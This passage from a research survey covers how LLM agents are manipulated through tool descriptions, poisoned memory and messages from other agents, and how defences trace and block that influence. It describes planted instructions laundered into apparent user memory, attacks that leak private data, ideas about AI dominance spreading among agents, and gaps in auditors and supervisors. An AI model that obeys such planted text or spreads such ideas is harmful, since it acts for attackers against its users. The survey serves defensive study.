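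Starting each description with the publisher's name did not stop any of the 72 attacks on one model. The agent repeated the attribution and then relied on the claim. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. Labels worked somewhat better against ordinary sales language. In an exploratory test by Wang, a "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of five models, whereas a general warning in the agent's instructions affected only one.

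Extracting claims from prose is the least reliable step because a language model has to do it. Two models flagged ordinary text at similar rates but agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either one flagged. An attacker who knew about the check could write claims that got past it, but those claims were so vague that they changed only 1.7% of choices.

The rule covers only a small part of the two cases in this section. The check lets through a seller's claim that experts recommend its headphones, whether or not it is true, because the claim is about the seller's own product. It lets through an author's praise of their own paper for the same reason. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't catch claims a source makes about itself, including those in ToolHijacker, which they consider the strongest published attack on an agent's choice of tools.

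A platform could extend the rule by treating an endorsement as a claim about the endorser. Only a review site could then assert that a product was its top pick, and the platform could check the site for that statement. This would catch a false endorsement attributed to a named source, but not one attributed to "audio experts", because the platform would have no specific source to check. Louck and colleagues did not test this extension.

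The rule would also flag too much in scientific papers. Authors are supposed to say where earlier methods fail, and they rarely have special authority over those methods. Even in a package registry, the rule can suppress a true warning that someone else's package has a security flaw. A platform can prevent this by putting recognised security teams on the list for such warnings, but an independent researcher who finds a real flaw would still not be on it.

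## Can influence be traced when it acts later, through memory or other agents?

The test of rewording a product description and repeating the choice works only while the description is in the agent's context. Many agents also store notes in a memory and retrieve them in later sessions. An outsider's text can then influence a payment days after the agent read it, when the context holds only a short note in the agent's own words. Planting text for this purpose is called memory poisoning. The prompts that Microsoft found behind "Summarize with AI" buttons were a commercial example.

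A check at the moment of payment might remove the note, rerun the decision and find that the payment depended on the note. But that wouldn't show who supplied the note's content, because a user's own saved preference would give the same result.

### How outside text becomes the agent's own note

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's memory can lose the source of an instruction. In its example, a web page contains an instruction to resume a certain workflow for future monitor setup. The agent summarises this as a "user workflow memory", and in a later task the note looks like something the user once decided. The summary keeps the action but omits that it came from a web page, and it contains no suspicious wording for a filter to find. In tests based on AgentDojo, small open models turned outside content into apparent user history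 in 96% to 100% of cases, even where few attacks went on to succeed.

Xu and colleagues propose that a summary may preserve information but never raise its authority. For a claim $q$ in a stored note $m$,

$$\mathrm{auth}(q, m) \leq \min_{o \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(q)} \mathrm{auth}(o)$$

where $\mathrm{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support the claim. A claim that rests on both a user's message and a web page therefore has only the web page's authority, unless the user has confirmed it. The surrounding software has to keep this record, because a model can write "user-confirmed" in a note whether or not it is true.

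The record also has to trace content past trusted tools to its original source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tests false content that arrives through a trusted tool which has read an attacker's data. Every attack succeeded when the content inherited the tool's trust level, and none succeeded when it kept the trust level of its original source. But keeping the original source's trust level also made the agent reject a true correction from a low-trust source.

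*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such rules with six current models. Each played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items. The table shows how many of those items later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Source labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
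| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the variation arose when the models read the documents. Llama saved something to memory from every planted document, while Haiku saved almost nothing. Filtering memory entries by keyword made no difference.

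Under enforcement, the software asks the user before an action relies on an untrusted note. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. Without an attacker, enforcement lowered the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100%, depending on the model, to 86% for every model. Each legitimate detail from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, required one exchange with the user. The planted texts were simple and not adapted to the defence, so real attacks could succeed more often.

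### Tracing an action back to its sources

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which audits the log of a run after it has finished. It looks for paths from outside sources to consequential tool calls, and covers three kinds of flow:

- Content can reach the call in copied or paraphrased form. In one example, a web page tells a research agent to include a patient's confidential details in a memo, reworded. The memo reveals the diagnosis and treatment without quoting the page.
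- A source can influence a choice without supplying the content. An email posing as a policy update makes an agent forward a customer's message to an attacker, but the forwarded message contains none of the email's text.
- An agent can reuse content across sessions. It stores a confidential revenue forecast from a document, and days later includes the figure in a report.

NeuroTaint records the run as a graph. Each node is a tool call, and the links carry labels that identify the original source. When the agent saves a note, NeuroTaint saves the label with it, and restores the label when the agent retrieves the note. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES, by contrast, erases its labels at the end of a run. The same paper notes that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so someone with write access to the memory store could change them.

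For each consequential call, NeuroTaint first checks whether the call's arguments contain content from the source. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source text, then for shared wording and similar meaning. Finally, it compares the call with the source one chunk at a time, because a planted paragraph may be a small part of a long page.

If nothing matches, NeuroTaint tests whether the source influenced the agent's choice. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a language model judge whether the agent would still make the same call. If the model judges that it would not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. This resembles the counterfactual tests that run before a tool call, except that the model only predicts what the agent would do. The prediction takes only 457 tokens on average, but it is weaker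 evidence than running the agent again.

Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. Outside content is meant to reach or influence the final call in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its alerts that were right, was therefore 187/203, or 0.921. Its recall, the share of real flows it found, was 187/200, or 0.935. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

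$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.921 \times 0.935}{0.921 + 0.935} \approx 0.928$$

A baseline in the style of FIDES had an F1 of 0.522. This is a very weak baseline, since flagging all 400 scenarios would have given an F1 of 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1). It flagged nothing in four of the frameworks. FIDES was designed to block calls during a run, while TaintBench is organised around the flows that NeuroTaint was designed to find. The two systems scored almost the same on two older benchmarks by other researchers, which label unsafe actions instead of flows.

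The TaintBench labels also describe what each scenario was designed to produce, not what the agent did. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stop some attacks before the final call. If so, some of the runs counted as misses had nothing to find, which makes it hard to say how well the audit would work on current agents.

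Ten of the 13 misses in the main test involved content whose meaning had weakened through paraphrasing or storage, where an investigator most needs help. NeuroTaint also raised a false alarm on 8% of the scenarios with no flow. If only one action in 100 had a flow, about 11% of its alerts would be correct. A correct alert doesn't establish wrongdoing, since Alice's account number also flows from a tool to a legitimate payment. A person or a second model has to make that judgement.

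### A proof about stored memory

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that limits influence in advance. The agent sees untrusted memories only as handles, as in Trident, and a separate model with no tools searches the text behind them. Before the agent can read or use a stored value, a gate shows a reviewer the exact value, its source and the user's instruction. The reviewer may be the user or a language model. If the reviewer approves, the system creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

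Suppose an agent searched for a dentist last week and saved a page with a planted instruction to forward the user's files. The user now asks it to email the dentist's number to a relative. The agent puts a handle in the body of the email, and the gate shows the reviewer what the handle refers to. The reviewer can approve the phone number or reject the planted instruction before the agent has read either.

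Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. The first, Action Integrity, requires every argument that reaches a sensitive tool to be either something the user typed or a value the user approved, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with the same typed inputs, starting point, schedule and random choices. Their untrusted content may differ in any way. If $D(\rho)$ is the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and $B(\rho)$ is everything the agent did, then

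$$D(\rho_1) = D(\rho_2) \implies B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

This is noninterference, except for influence that passes through the display. It helps an investigator because any change an attacker made to the agent's behaviour must come with a difference in the display record.

Both proofs assume that the system labels sources correctly, never alters a stored entry, and displays exactly what the agent will use. Action Integrity also assumes that reviewers approve only values the user wants used with that tool. The Lean proof assistant has checked the core for the single-user case, but this doesn't show that a company's software matches the model.

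The system records influence through the display but doesn't prevent it. An attacker can write a persuasive memory, the reviewer can approve it, and the agent can then read it and base its plan on it. Approval is also tied to a value and a tool, not a whole transaction, so a user who approves a supplier's account number for one invoice has approved it for later payments of any amount. Santos-Grueiro's proposed single-use permits would prevent this but require more approvals.

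PerMIT's tests used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a stored email makes the agent leak private data in a later session. In the main tests, up to 80% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, but none succeeded against PerMIT with a language model as reviewer. With a gate that approved everything, at most 10% succeeded, so the reviewers' decisions account for only part of the protection. The benchmark has 20 test cases per memory system, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The reviewing models also rejected 8% to 32% of legitimate requests.

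### Replaying a failed run

After a bad payment, an investigator may also want to know which of the agent's steps led to it. Reading the log is a poor way to find out. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best models identified the responsible step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark of failed runs. Shah's software instead returns the agent to a chosen step, has the same model make that decision again, and lets the run finish. It repeats this many times and measures how often the bad outcome recurs.

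An agent might read a customer's message containing a planted demand for a refund, look up the order, decide to give the refund, pay it, and send a reply. If the agent decides to refund 60% of the time (an invented figure), redoing the decision avoids the refund in 40% of replays. Redoing the lookup also avoids it in 40%, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a fresh choice still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

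This method can miss the strongest attacks. If the planted text persuades the agent every time, redoing the decision never changes anything, so no step stands out. The investigator would have to replace the text itself. Shah's software allows this, but the reported validation covers only repeated decisions.

Delayed attacks often need two things to go wrong, such as saving a planted note and later trusting it. Shah divides responsibility between steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be considered. In one test, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and each did so 30% of the time when repeated. With both steps left to chance, the outcome is bad 9% of the time. With one fixed at its original bad choice, this rises to 30%, and with both fixed, to 100%. Each step's share is therefore

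$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\big] = 0.455$$

The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. Such checks on small artificial models are the only validation so far.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step in a failed run with a corrected version and attributes the failure to that step if the run then succeeds. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). On three of its four benchmarks, however, a model predicted the result of the correction without anything being rerun. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure, since a second try may succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures this luck by replaying the agent's own action from a random step, and 27.7% of those replays succeeded. It subtracts a baseline of this kind from every score.

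All of this work concerns ordinary failures more than attacks. Replay also requires restoring the agent's environment. Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop and checked that every earlier observation was reproduced exactly. A real investigator would need the web pages, the tools' data and the agent's memory as they were at the time. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats deciding which reconstructed contexts are good enough to analyse as a separate problem.

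### When one agent influences another

Agents also influence each other through messages and shared files. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) seeded one agent in a team of six with an idea and a drive to spread it, then checked the other agents' memory files to see which had adopted it. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones. An idea about AI dominating humans spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 agents. A short warning in the agents' instructions gave almost complete protection.

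In longer chains, where each agent's context was wiped between meetings, some ideas changed but kept spreading just as well. One began as a claim about American technological dominance and ended as a remark about dependence on a type of computer system. Comparing the first and last messages would not reveal the connection, so an investigator would need a record of each exchange.

The risk depends on both how often agents meet and how easily they are persuaded. If each meeting passes on an idea with probability $p$, the idea tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than $1/p$ others, or more than five if $p$ is 20%. *ValueFlow* (2026) finds that one agent's susceptibility strongly predicts how far a shift in values spreads through a network.

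An attack can spread between agents that don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that, in simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, an attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants linked only by their users' shared documents, in chains of up to eight steps. Strict limits on outside connections would remove the main route tested.

PerMIT tries to make shared memory safer by requiring ten users or agents to approve an entry before others can use it without review. If each reviewer catches at least 60% of poisoned entries, the calculated chance that one gets through is below 0.9% per attempt. But the risk rises if reviewers make the same mistakes, which seems likely when they all use the same model.

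### Stopping an action or explaining it later

Auditors can take their time and use the whole run, but a check before a payment has to be made without knowing the outcome. Canale and Soulis compared the two tasks on the same 62 failing runs. In one, a model saw the whole run, knew that it had failed and could replace any one action. In the other, it saw the run as it happened and could replace one action just before an irreversible step, such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points after the fact but only 30.6 live. For the other three models, the difference was not significant.

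Hindsight therefore helped less than one might expect. The live supervisors also intervened in only one to eight of 25 runs that would have succeeded without help. But the failures were ordinary errors by small models, and no attacker was trying to influence the supervisor, which reads the same text as the agent.

For an irreversible action, a less accurate check beforehand can be more useful than a more accurate audit afterward. A check that stops 70% of bad payments prevents more loss than an audit that later explains 95% of them, unless the bank can reverse the payments. The case for checking first is weaker when an action is easy to undo, because false alarms delay legitimate work.

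Audits are more useful for limiting further harm. The same planted document may have influenced notes in other sessions or reached other users' agents, and an operator who identifies it can look for everything derived from it. In Motwani's enforced system, retracting a source removes everything it influenced. However, Motwani found that this works only if the record of the source is preserved when the agent takes notes, so an operator has to start keeping that record before anyone suspects an attack.
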